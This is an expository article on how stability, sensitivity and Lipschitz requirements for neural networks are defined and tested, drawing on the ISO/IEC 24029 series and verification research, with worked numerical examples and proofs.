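# Stability, sensitivity and invariance: what they require of a neural network when its input is perturbed, and how each is tested

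## Networks, perturbations and the standards that name these properties

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. Its robustness is its ability to keep performing well when conditions change. Much of the work on robustness concerns changes to the input, such as extra noise in a photograph, a slight difference in the angle of a patient in a scanner, or a customer's spelling mistake. A tester may require the output to stay the same, which is a stability requirement, or allow it to change within a stated limit, which is a sensitivity requirement.

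The two names come from ISO/IEC 24029, a series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 1, an overview, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021). Part 2, on mathematical proof, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Part 3, on statistical methods, is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), whose draft text is dated 8 December 2025.

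### From input to output

For a network that sorts images into classes, the input x is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. The network computes k scores f₁(x), …, fₖ(x), one per class, and a score can be any real number. A further step, usually the softmax function, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / (exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(fₖ(x)))

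A classifier's label is the class with the highest score. Practitioners read the scores as probabilities and call the highest one the network's confidence, though a label with 99% confidence can be wrong. A regression network has no label, and its output is a quantity, such as a distance in metres.

Suppose a classifier gives an image the scores 2.0 for car, 1.0 for truck and 0.1 for airplane. Softmax turns these into roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is "car" with a confidence of 66%. The margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores, is 1.0. Adding noise to the image then changes the scores to 1.6, 1.5 and 0.1. Confidence drops to 47% and the margin to 0.1, but the label is still "car", so a tester who compares only labels would miss the large change in confidence. Scores can also change without affecting the probabilities or the label, as happens when 5 is added to every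 score.

A requirement is therefore ambiguous until it specifies the output it applies to. For labels, the tester counts flips, which are perturbations that change the label. For scores, confidences and regression outputs, the tester measures the output displacement, which is the distance between the outputs for the original and perturbed inputs.

### Perturbation sets and their size

A perturbation is a specified change to an input, and a perturbation set contains every change that a requirement covers. Researchers often define the set as all changes δ no larger than some number ε, where δ turns an input x into x + δ. Two ways of measuring the size of δ are common.

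- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the input, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

A reported perturbation size ε is close to meaningless without the distance measure and pixel scale used. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and an ℓ2 distance of 1. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 on both measures. The two changes are the same size in ℓ2 but differ a hundredfold in ℓ∞. In general, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ for a perturbation δ of an image with d pixels, so the two distances can differ widely when d is large.

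Neither distance suits every kind of change. Rotating a sharp photograph by a few degrees greatly alters many pixels along every edge in the image, although it looks almost the same to a person. For rotations, it makes more sense to define the set by angle. Text has no obvious numerical distance, so the set might be a list of permitted edits, such as swapping two neighbouring letters.

Even a modest set of perturbations can be too large to test in full. In Part 2, ISO/IEC gives an example of a question with a definite true or false answer: does the label change when someone modifies the value of an arbitrary pixel? An 8-bit colour pixel has 256³ possible values, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 840 billion one-pixel variants. Checking ten thousand of them a second would take more than two and a half years for that one image.

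A tester who cannot try every perturbation can draw some at random or search for the worst one. Random drawing estimates the violation probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn perturbation breaks the requirement. Worst-case search looks for a single perturbation that breaks it, and researchers call a successful result an adversarial example. The two methods can give very different results. If one perturbation in a million flips the label, the network fails the worst-case requirement, but a thousand random draws will show no flip about 99.9% of the time.

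Geometry gives a reason to expect such gaps. Suppose a score behaves near x like a linear function with weight vector w. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can move the score by at most ε‖w‖₂, and only if it points along w. A perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically moves the score by about ε‖w‖₂/√d, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 input values, that is a hundred times less than the maximum. A network can therefore keep the same prediction under heavy random noise but change it under a much smaller perturbation that an attacker has computed from its weights.

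### The domain of use, and local against global properties

No network works on everything it could be given. In Part 2, ISO/IEC defines a domain as the set of possible inputs, characterized by attributes of the environment. Its example for face capture includes a minimum face size of 40 by 40 pixels and more than 70% of the face visible. The developers promise performance only within those limits, so only a failure inside them breaks that promise.

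The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 gives the two cases separate names. For a speech recognizer built for the German spoken in Germany, handling background chatter or a poor microphone is in-domain robustness. Austrian German is outside the domain, but testing on it can still give users useful information without implying that the system suits Austrian speakers. A shift in proportions also counts. If the intended speakers are half men and half women but the actual speakers are 80% men, measured performance can change even though no individual recording is unusual.

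Within a domain, a property can be local or global. A local property concerns the surroundings of one particular input. The example in Part 2 is an image that the network correctly classifies as a car. The property holds if every image produced by rotating the original within 5 degrees also gets the label "car". The range is continuous and includes angles such as 2.5 and 2.51 degrees, so a tester who tries only whole degrees checks just ten of the rotated images. ISO/IEC points out that a proof for this image does not extend to other samples in the dataset.

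A global property holds for all possible inputs, which makes it stronger than a local one and harder to write down. In an air-traffic collision avoidance system, each input has a meaning, so an engineer can list its valid values. Single pixels have no such meaning, and most combinations of pixel values look like static. A classifier also cannot be stable everywhere if its label switches from "car" to "truck" along a continuous path of inputs, because a tiny perturbation can flip the label of any input close enough to the switch. This is one reason most requirements for image classifiers are local, and testers check them on many images in turn.

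### Four statistical terms

The null hypothesis is the claim that a test on samples is designed to refute. A cautious tester chooses the claim that the network fails, for instance that the violation probability is 1% or more, so that the network passes only if there is evidence against that claim. A test's error rate is how often it would give the wrong result over many repetitions. There is one error rate for passing a network that should fail and another for failing a network that should pass.

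A confidence bound is a limit that the tester computes from the sample, using a method that gives a limit on the correct side of the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. Suppose twenty random perturbations of an image produce no flip. If the true probability of a flip were 14%, twenty perturbations would still produce no flips almost 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049. The 95% upper confidence bound is therefore about 14%, which is a weak result for a test with no failures.

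That calculation assumes an independent sample, in which no draw carries information about another beyond what their common source implies. This assumption is easy to break by accident. For example, a hundred noisy copies of each of ten photographs give a thousand outputs, but only ten photographs' worth of evidence about photographs in general. Jamison (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a related distinction in its guidance on benchmarks, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy over the broader population of similar questions. The institute notes that the two need different calculations.

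### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

Part 1 came out in March 2021 as a technical report, which gives background and imposes no requirements. In it ISO/IEC defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances", and a note adds that the circumstances can include hardware failure. Nobody can test "any circumstances", and the report treats the available methods as partial indicators that an evaluator has to combine. It sorts them into three families. Statistical methods check whether a measured property reaches a target on given datasets. Formal methods check whether a property is provable over a whole domain. Empirical methods, such as field trials, rely on observation and expert judgement.

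Part 2 followed in August 2023 as a full international standard on formal methods. The analyst expresses the network and the requirement mathematically, then applies a technique such as a solver, which ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A proof is stronger evidence than any number of passing samples. But ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale, and it identifies self-attention as the hardest part of a transformer to verify. Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models, and self-attention is the operation they use to combine information from different parts of the input. For the largest networks, sampling is therefore often the only practical option.

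Part 3 deals with sampling. The German standards body DIN dates the start of ISO/IEC's project to 22 August 2023, within weeks of Part 2's publication. In the December 2025 draft, ISO/IEC presents statistical methods as a way to complement proof and explore varying conditions more widely. It also acknowledges that methods which estimate a violation probability are not sound, meaning they give no guarantee. It adds that they "can explore the entire input space", which is true only in the sense that a sample may come from anywhere in that space, since no sample can cover all of it.

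The draft went out for comment early in 2026. BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), the British edition of the draft, is dated 2 February. The Greek standards body took comments on ISO/IEC's text until 27 March, and Serbia's standards body lists 28 April as the close of the enquiry on it. A draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, followed by a confirmation vote on a final draft (ISO, 2026). The December 2025 text is marked as subject to change without notice and not to be referred to as an international standard, so a published edition could word its definitions differently.

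### Relevance and reachability

In Part 2, ISO/IEC names four robustness properties: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. The draft of Part 3 keeps all four. ISO/IEC does not claim that the list is complete. Of the four, only stability and sensitivity compare the output before a perturbation with the output after it.

Relevance concerns which parts of the input produced the output, and in what order of importance. An analyst might check that the pixels that count most towards the label "vehicle" lie on the wheels. A classifier could keep its label under every perturbation in a set and still fail this check because it was responding to the road beneath the car. Relevance is also a looser property, since ISO/IEC accepts that two networks can have very different relevance results that are both acceptable, and suggests that the experts could settle disagreements by a vote. The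 draft of Part 3 warns that each analysis is valid for only one input, and that generalizing from many analyses amplifies the bias of whoever interpreted them.

Reachability concerns the states a system can enter when the network's outputs help to determine its next inputs. For an aircraft collision avoidance network, the question is whether the aircraft can ever reach a collision state, given a model of its motion and surroundings. Bounding the error of each output is not enough to answer this. If every steering command is off by a small amount in the same direction, the errors can add up over hundreds of steps, or the environment may cancel them out. The ISO/IEC draft therefore describes reachability as a variation of stability or sensitivity with the agent in a loop, where the test inputs form a coherent sequence instead of independent cases. Sampling works less well for such sequences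 because there are very many of them, the few that lead to a forbidden state are easy to miss, and the chance of having missed one is hard to estimate. For this reason, the draft recommends statistical methods for reachability only when the network's output space is small enough and the tester can run enough sequences to cover it.

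## What stability and sensitivity each require

Stability and sensitivity both require all inputs in some region of the input space to "fall within the same region of the output space", in the words of *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019). That output region is a single value for stability, while for sensitivity it contains everything within the tolerance of the original output.

### The conditions as formulas

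Let x be the input, T a perturbation from the stated set, and T(x) the perturbed input. For added noise v, T(x) = x + v. Let f(x) be whichever output the tester has chosen to compare, and d a distance between outputs that is zero only when they are equal. Each of these conditions has to hold for every T in the set:

- Stability at x: f(T(x)) = f(x)
- Sensitivity requirement at x, with tolerance δ: d(f(T(x)), f(x)) ≤ δ
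- Lipschitz requirement at x, with constant L: d(f(T(x)), f(x)) ≤ L · ‖T(x) − x‖

Stability is the same as a sensitivity requirement with δ = 0. In the Lipschitz form, the allowed change in output grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car in front as 20.0 metres, and the perturbation set contains all noise up to size 0.1. With a fixed tolerance of 0.5 metres, every perturbed estimate must lie between 19.5 and 20.5. A Lipschitz requirement with L = 5 metres per unit of noise also allows a change of 0.5 metres at size 0.1, but only 0.1 metres at size 0.02 and 0.005 metres at size 0.001. If noise of size 0.02 moves the estimate to 20.3, the network meets the fixed tolerance but breaks the Lipschitz requirement. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), a case study that uses a fixed bound, notes that a counterexample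 to the fixed bound also violates the matching Lipschitz condition, but not the other way around. Under the Lipschitz requirement, the output also cannot jump at x, because the allowed change shrinks to zero with the perturbation, whereas a fixed tolerance δ permits a jump of up to δ.

Closeness within a tolerance, unlike equality, is not transitive. If two perturbed inputs both get the original's label, "car", they also agree with each other. But distance estimates of 19.5 and 20.5 metres can each be within tolerance of the original 20.0 and still be a metre apart. Over a chain of perturbations these differences can add up, and both of the proofs below depend on this.

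The perturbation set also needs to be limited to valid inputs. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language in which engineers write such requirements for a solver, requires every pixel in the perturbed image to be between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.98 can then rise by only 0.02, even if the noise limit is 0.05. Without this condition, a network could fail the requirement because of an image that no camera can produce.

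### The closed question and the open one

In Part 2, ISO/IEC distinguishes two ways to pose a stability property. The closed form is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the variation is under a given threshold. In the open-ended form, the answer is the largest stable domain.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a built-in limit on sensitivity, calls the corresponding tasks verification and certification. A verifier receives a classifier, an input and a radius ε, and either establishes that the label is the same throughout that radius or returns "unknown". A complete verifier also produces a counterexample whenever the label is not stable. Complete verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows, and practical verifiers often return "unknown" instead.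 A certification program receives only the classifier and the input, and returns a radius within which the label cannot change, though not necessarily the largest such radius. If the nearest input with a different label is at distance 0.047, then 0.01 and 0.04 are both valid certificates.

A tester can answer the open question by repeating the closed one, because a label that is stable within some radius is stable within every smaller radius. The tester starts with an upper limit of 0.16 and keeps halving the interval. If the nearest flip is at 0.047, a complete verifier rejects 0.08, accepts 0.04, and then rejects 0.06 and 0.05. After four calls, the tester knows that the stable radius is between 0.04 and 0.05. Vehicle includes a rougher version as an exercise, in which the reader verifies 500 images at several values of ε and records the share that passes at each.

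For a sensitivity requirement, a tester can fix the tolerance and look for the largest perturbation set over which the network meets it, or fix the perturbation set and look for the smallest tolerance the network meets. That smallest tolerance is the largest output displacement over the set. According to ISO/IEC, sensitivity criteria usually fix both, setting a threshold on the output over a specified range of input changes.

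### How the output type decides the matter

Labels such as "car" and "truck" have no natural distance between them. The simplest choice is d = 0 if two labels are equal and d = 1 if they differ. Any tolerance below 1 then forbids every change of label, which is the same requirement as stability, and a tolerance of 1 or more allows every change. Ordered labels make it possible to allow small changes but not large ones. If a network grades tumours from 1 to 4 and d is the difference between grades, a tolerance of 1 allows a move to a neighbouring grade, but a tolerance of 0.9 still allows no change.

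A tester who wants something between these extremes has to compare a richer output than the single label. One option is the set of the k highest-scoring classes, which may stay the same even if its members change order. Another is the confidence. Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, start from what they call standard local robustness, which is stability of the label for every image within ε of the original, and define three variants that use confidence:

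- Relaxed robustness ignores a flip if the network's confidence in the new label is below a threshold τ.
- Strong robustness applies to images that start with a confidence of at least τ₁. The label has to stay the same, and the confidence in it has to stay above a lower threshold τ₂.
- Smoothness requires the confidence in the original class to change by less than τ, in either direction.

Their examples come from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with each colour value changed by at most 16/255. One network labelled an image as a ship with 96.17% confidence, and a perturbation within that limit lowered the confidence to 22.21% without changing the label. That image passes the standard and relaxed tests but fails the strong one if τ₂ is 30%. Another image went from horse at 85.64% to deer at 24.13%. This flip violates stability, but relaxed robustness with a threshold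 of 80% allows it. For a truck that started at 51.04%, Afzal and colleagues found one perturbation that raised the confidence to 96.57% and another that lowered it to 3.7%. The label must also have flipped at 3.7%, because the top class out of ten always has at least 10%.

Exact stability becomes far more restrictive when the output is a continuous quantity. Suppose f is stable at x under all added noise of size up to ε. Then f(x + v) = f(x) for every such v, so f is constant on the whole ball of radius ε around x. At a single input that might be acceptable. Now require it at every input, and take any two inputs x and y joined by a straight line inside the domain. Divide the line into n steps, each no longer than ε, with end points x₀ = x, x₁, …, xₙ = y. Stability at each point gives

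f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ)

and therefore f(x) = f(y). The distance estimator would have to report 20.0 metres for every car on every road. Rounding its output to whole metres does not solve the problem, because it turns the quantity into a label that switches from 19 to 20 somewhere.

Regression therefore needs a tolerance. If each step may change the output by up to δ, n steps may change it by up to nδ, which can still be too little. On images with pixel values from 0 to 1, any two images are at most 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so 100 steps of size 0.01 connect them. If the tolerance is 0.5 metres at every possible image, for noise up to 0.01, the outputs for any two images can differ by at most 50 metres. No network could satisfy that requirement and also measure distances from 5 to 80 metres correctly. The tester would have to loosen the tolerance, shrink the noise or restrict the requirement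 to a smaller domain.

### Why every useful classifier has unstable points

A classifier can be locally constant almost everywhere because its output changes in jumps. But it cannot be stable everywhere if it uses two or more labels on a connected domain (one that is not split into separate pieces).

Suppose the domain contains an input x with the label "car" and an input y with some other label, and a continuous path γ(t) leads from γ(0) = x to γ(1) = y without leaving the domain. Let t* be the smallest number that is at least as large as every t for which γ(t) has the label "car". Then there are "car" inputs on the path at t* or arbitrarily close before it. If t* is less than 1, every later input on the path has a different label. If t* equals 1, then γ(t*) is y, which has a different label. In both cases, every ball around γ(t*) contains inputs with the label "car" and inputs without it,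 so at least one has a different label from γ(t*). The classifier is therefore unstable at γ(t*) for every ε greater than 0.

The result also holds for connected domains in which some pairs of inputs have no path between them. If every input had some radius of stability, each "car" input would have a neighbourhood of only "car" inputs, and every other input would have a neighbourhood containing no "car" inputs. The two groups would then split the domain into separate pieces, which is impossible because the domain is connected.

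At a fixed ε, the unstable inputs form a band, and doubling ε widens it. Any input closer than ε to γ(t*) is also unstable, because the ε-ball around it contains inputs with both kinds of label.

A domain with gaps is an exception. If every valid image of a car is more than ε away from every valid image of a truck, and the requirement covers only valid images, a classifier that separates the two can be stable throughout. The discrete pixel values of digital images create such gaps on their own only if ε is smaller than one brightness step. The perturbation set then contains only the unchanged image, so every classifier passes. With ε of at least one step, a tester can turn any image into any other by changing one value by one step at a time. If the two images have different labels, the label must change between two neighbours on that path, and the classifier is unstable there.

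Adding an "unsure" label does not help, because it is one more label and creates new switches, such as between "7" and "unsure" in a digit classifier. Relaxed robustness can hold at every point of a connected domain if the confidence stays below τ for a distance greater than ε on each side of every switch, because then no input has a confident contrary label within its ball.

Brau and colleagues similarly conclude that no classifier with more than one label is Lipschitz in the strict sense, because a function that meets a Lipschitz condition everywhere is continuous and a classifier's label jumps. When researchers describe a classifier as Lipschitz, they mean that the function that computes its scores is Lipschitz. Limiting how fast the scores can change guarantees that the label stays the same within a radius that depends on the margin.

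### Constant networks, stable mistakes and one-sided requirements

A network that labels every image "car" is stable under any perturbation set. It also satisfies every sensitivity requirement, including δ = 0, and every Lipschitz requirement, including L = 0. None of the formulas excludes this network, because none of them depends on the correct label.

The usual remedy is to score stability and correctness together. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy at radius ε as the probability that the network classifies a randomly drawn input correctly and is stable within ε of it. On ten equally common classes, the constant network scores 10% at every radius. If a useful network classifies 95% of images correctly and is stable on 60% of those, it scores 57%. At a large enough ε, its score can fall below the constant network's 10%. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without ordinary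 accuracy.

A network can also be stable and wrong. If it labels a photograph of a truck as "car", and does the same for every image within ε, it meets the stability requirement at that photograph. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate covers only stability, so even a confidently wrong prediction can be certified. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the time of use.

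During testing the true answer is often available, and some definitions use it. Vehicle's specification compares the network's label for each perturbed image with the label from the dataset, whereas Afzal and colleagues compare it with the network's own label for the original image. The two versions can disagree only on images that the network originally misclassifies. At ε = 0, where the image is unchanged, every network passes the comparison with its own label, while the comparison with the dataset label amounts to an ordinary accuracy test. A failure against the dataset label may therefore have nothing to do with the perturbation, so the tester has to check how the network classifies the original image.

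In some tests the output should move in one direction. The draft of Part 3 has an example, given alongside the CheckList method for testing language systems, in which the tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text. ISO/IEC expects the confidence in the positive sentiment class to increase, or at least not to fall by more than a certain threshold. With p(x) as the positive score of the text, the second version is

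p(T(x)) ≥ p(x) − δ

Suppose a complaint about cold food scores 0.30, and adding "but I loved the staff" raises it to 0.55. This is the desired response, but it breaks an ordinary sensitivity requirement with a tolerance of 0.1. A fall to 0.22 would meet that requirement, even though it is the error the tester is looking for. The one-sided condition with δ = 0 accepts the rise and rejects the fall. Requiring a strict increase would also reject a constant network, which the weaker condition accepts, but it penalizes a text that already scores 0.999 and has almost no room to rise. ISO/IEC calls this test "sensitivity to vocabulary" and lists it among examples of stability, although it tests neither sensitivity nor stability as the formulas define them.

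One-sided requirements make sense only when the perturbation has a direction. Suppose every perturbation T in the set can be undone by another in the set, and the condition holds at every input. Applying the condition to x gives p(T(x)) ≥ p(x) − δ, and applying it to T(x) with the reverse perturbation gives p(x) ≥ p(T(x)) − δ. The two scores therefore differ by at most δ, which is the two-sided requirement. So a one-sided condition on all small noise, or on all rotations, is equivalent to a two-sided one if the tester imposes it at every input. A condition on added praise remains one-sided because the tester never removes praise.

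### Four definitions from verification research

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, traced the competing definitions of robustness to the training methods behind them. Each definition concerns a training input x̂ with the true label y, and every x within ε of it:

- Classification robustness: class y has the highest score at x. This is what developers aim for when they add perturbed copies of images to the training data.
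- Strong classification robustness: the probability of class y at x is at least η.
- Standard robustness: the output at x is within δ of the output at x̂. This corresponds to adversarial training, in which developers train the network on the worst perturbations they can find.
- Lipschitz robustness: the output changes by at most L times the distance between x and x̂.

Classification robustness requires the label to be stable and to be correct at x̂. Standard robustness is a sensitivity requirement. It is easily confused with "standard local robustness", which Afzal and colleagues use to mean stability of the label.

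The strong version exists because developers cannot put classification robustness directly into the training objective. Training adjusts the weights by following gradients, and picking the highest score is not differentiable, but a probability threshold has a usable gradient. Casadio and colleagues recommend setting η above 0.5, since a class with more than half the probability must be the most probable. With η = 0.4, a network could give the true class 0.42, give another class 0.45, and still pass.

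Casadio and colleagues compare standard and classification robustness using two hypothetical images of a handwritten 7. The network gives the first image an 85% probability of being a 7. A fall to 83% satisfies both definitions because the change is small and the label stays the same, while a fall to 45% violates both because the change is large and the label becomes 9. The second image starts at 51%. A rise to 91% satisfies only classification robustness, since the label stays the same but the output moves by 40 percentage points. A fall to 49% satisfies only standard robustness, since the output moves by just 2 points but the label changes. Casadio and colleagues favor standard robustness in both of these cases.

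Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification forms where possible, partly because these can produce contradictory specifications. Suppose two training images with different labels lie no more than 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is then within ε of both, so classification robustness requires the network to give it both labels, which is impossible. Standard robustness avoids this contradiction because the output for the halfway image can lie between the outputs for the other two. How much this objection matters depends on the data. They concede that most classification datasets assign a single label to each input, so the assumption that the inputs lie away from any boundary is usually valid.

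They also used the solver Marabou to try to prove the properties for small networks trained in different ways. They used 200 test images from each of two datasets, one of clothing and one of German traffic signs. The perturbation limit was 0.1 in ℓ∞ distance, with δ = 10 and L = 10. The figures are the percentages of images for which the property held.

| Property | Clothing, ordinary training | Clothing, Lipschitz training | Traffic signs, ordinary training | Traffic signs, Lipschitz training |
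|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | 1.5 | 34.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Standard robustness | 0.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Lipschitz robustness | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Training for the Lipschitz property greatly improved standard robustness, but the property itself never held. The settings partly explain this. At a distance of 0.1, the edge of the ball, a Lipschitz constant of 10 allows an output change of 1, whereas the standard requirement allowed 10, so the Lipschitz requirement was ten times stricter even there. Casadio and colleagues also conclude that Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers like Marabou, so this result may partly reflect the limits of the tool. The clothing network trained for the Lipschitz property met the standard requirement on every image but kept the correct label on only about a third of them, so a tolerance of 10 score units was evidently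 too wide to prevent the label from changing.

Casadio and colleagues rate Lipschitz robustness as the most desirable of the four properties and the hardest to interpret. An engineer can make sense of a distance between images and a distance between probability distributions, but it is much less clear why the second should be, say, no more than twice the first.

### The wording of the standards

ISO/IEC's wording is looser than any of these formulas. Part 2 defines stability as the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change, and sensitivity as the extent to which it varies. On this reading, they are opposite ends of one scale, and a network can have more or less of each. Whether a network passes or fails depends on what the standard calls a criterion. A stability criterion has to specify the input domain, the output space and the expected property, and a sensitivity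 criterion has to specify the domain and the thresholds.

Part 2 does not clearly separate requiring the same output from allowing a limited change. ISO/IEC's sample question for closed-form stability is "is the variation under this threshold?", which is a sensitivity requirement. For regression, the standard describes a stability criterion as assessing whether the regression "remains stable" on the domain, but does not specify how much change that permits. It must permit some, because otherwise only a constant function would pass. The standard's recommendations fit the mathematics better. ISO/IEC recommends stability for decisions such as classification and identification, and considers sensitivity especially suitable for interpolation and regression. It also advises against applying a stability property to a chaotic system, except to compare networks.

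The draft of Part 3 defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". The word "invariant" allows no tolerance, so this matches the formula for stability. The draft describes sensitivity as the ability to produce outputs "within a certain neighborhood", or else as the variation of the model's confidence, when the inputs vary. The first description reverses the meaning in Part 2, where a highly sensitive network is one whose output moves a lot, because a network with a strong "ability" to stay within a neighbourhood has an output that moves little. Elsewhere, the draft uses the everyday sense, describing a model whose performance drops under noise as "sensitive to small input changes". According to a note in the draft, its concepts are only partly aligned with those of Part 2.

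Part 2 also contains a note that, taken literally, contradicts the definition of sensitivity directly above it. In the draft that went to a vote in 2022, ISO/IEC attached a note to each definition, describing stability as "not responding to change when input change is noise" and sensitivity as "responding to change when input change is informative". A copy that ISO/IEC released in May 2022 has the same text. In the published standard of August 2023, ISO/IEC reworded both notes. A more stable network is now described as less likely to change its output when the input changes are noise, and a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which is the opposite of the 2022 note on sensitivity. The most likely explanation is an editing slip, with "less likely" carried over from the stability note where "more likely" was meant. Anyone who relies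 on the standard should follow the definition.

According to the 2022 notes, a good network ignores noise and responds to information. The formulas don't distinguish between the two, so the tester has to do so by choosing the perturbation set. For a stability requirement on a digit reader, the set should include random changes to a few pixels but not the added stroke that turns a 1 into a 7.

### Other uses of the two words

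Both words have established meanings in neighbouring fields. In learning theory, stability is a property of the training method. Let A(S) be the network that method A produces from training set S, and let S′ be the same set with one example replaced. The method is uniformly stable with constant β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β

for all such pairs of training sets and every test example z, where ℓ is the error measure. The perturbation affects the training data, and the example that the network is tested on stays fixed. Since the definition includes a tolerance, it resembles a sensitivity requirement more than a stability requirement. Theorists use it to bound the gap between training error and error on new data. It gives no information about noise in the input, and a very stable training method can produce a network whose labels flip easily.

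In medical diagnostics, sensitivity is the share of actual cases that a test detects. If 100 patients have a tumour and the network flags 90 of them, its sensitivity is 90%, regardless of how its output changes when the scans are perturbed. A network that labels every scan "tumour" has a diagnostic sensitivity of 100%, even though its output never changes with the input. A specification that requires "high sensitivity" of a medical network therefore needs to state which meaning applies.

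| Term and source | What it means | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| ε-robustness, Brau and colleagues | The label stays the same within ε | Stability |
| Standard local robustness, Afzal and colleagues | The label stays the same within ε | Stability |
| Classification robustness, Casadio and colleagues | The true class has the highest score within ε | Stability plus a correct label |
| Standard robustness, Casadio and colleagues | The output stays within δ of the original | Sensitivity requirement |
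| Smoothness, Afzal and colleagues | The confidence in the original class changes by less than τ | Sensitivity requirement on one confidence |
| Closed-form stability, ISO/IEC, Part 2 | The variation is under a threshold | Sensitivity requirement |
| Stability, ISO/IEC, draft of Part 3 | The output is invariant under specified perturbations | Stability |
| Sensitivity, ISO/IEC, draft of Part 3 | The outputs stay within a neighbourhood, or the confidence varies | Sensitivity requirement, or the measured sensitivity |
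| Stability in learning theory | Replacing one training example changes the error by at most β | A tolerance on changes to the training data |
| Sensitivity in diagnostics | The share of actual cases detected | A measure of accuracy, with no perturbation |

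## When one requirement implies the other, and when each is the wrong demand

Knowing how fast a classifier's scores can change lets a tester conclude that its label is stable, provided the tester also knows how far the chosen class's score is ahead of the others.

### From a Lipschitz constant to a stable label

Let c be the class with the highest score at x, and let j be any other class. The gap between them is gⱼ(x) = f_c(x) − fⱼ(x), which is positive at x. The label can change to j only where this gap has fallen to zero or below. If Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of the gap, then for any added perturbation v

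|gⱼ(x + v) − gⱼ(x)| ≤ Lⱼ · ‖v‖

and so

gⱼ(x + v) ≥ gⱼ(x) − Lⱼ · ‖v‖

The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖v‖ is less than gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. Class c has to stay ahead of every rival, so the label cannot change while

‖v‖ < min over j ≠ c of gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove this result in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and illustrate it with a cone. From its value at x, the gap can fall no faster than a line of slope −Lⱼ, so the prediction cannot flip before that line reaches zero. They write ≤ instead of <, but the two scores can tie at equality, so the strict inequality is safer.

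If the gap is 3 and Lⱼ is 6, the radius is 3/6 = 0.5. A perturbation of size 0.4 can reduce the gap by at most 2.4, which leaves at least 0.6. If a second rival class has a gap of 4 and a constant of 10, its ratio is 0.4, so the guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.4 even though the second gap is larger. The gaps alone therefore do not show which class could overtake the predicted class under the smallest perturbation.

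Sometimes the tester has only a constant L that applies to each score separately. The top score may then fall by as much as L‖v‖ while a rival rises by the same amount, so the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by 2L. This radius can be much smaller than the true one. For example, if two scores always change by the same amount, the gap between them stays constant, however large L is.

The same reasoning applies to a fixed tolerance. If no score can move by more than δ, the label is stable whenever the margin exceeds 2δ. Casadio and colleagues discuss two handwritten 7s that illustrate this. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the label cannot change for the 7 classified with 85% confidence, because the next class has at most 15%, but it can change for the 7 whose top two scores are 51% and 49%.

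The Lipschitz constant must be calculated for the same distance that measures the perturbation. Suppose the gap is a linear function of 10,000 pixels with a weight of 0.01 on each. Its constant is 1 for ℓ2 distance, because √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. For ℓ∞ distance it is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, because changes to all the pixels can move the gap in the same direction. A gap of 3 then gives a radius of 3 in ℓ2 but only 0.03 in ℓ∞.

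The constant also only needs to hold near x. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, notes that a deep network's global constant can be large even where its local gradients are small. Suppose the gap is 3 and the global constant is 60, which gives a radius of 3/60 = 0.05. If the constant within 0.3 of x is only 6, the ratio rises to 3/6 = 0.5, but the guarantee stops at 0.3 because the local constant may not hold beyond that distance. The local constant must be a proven upper bound, since an estimate from samples gives no certificate, as *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) points out.

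### Why the converse fails

A stable label does not limit how sensitive the scores are. Multiplying every score of a network by 1,000 keeps the classes in the same order at every input, so every label and every radius of stability stays the same, but the scores move 1,000 times as far under each perturbation. In the example above, the gap becomes 3,000 and its constant becomes 6,000, so the ratio is still 0.5.

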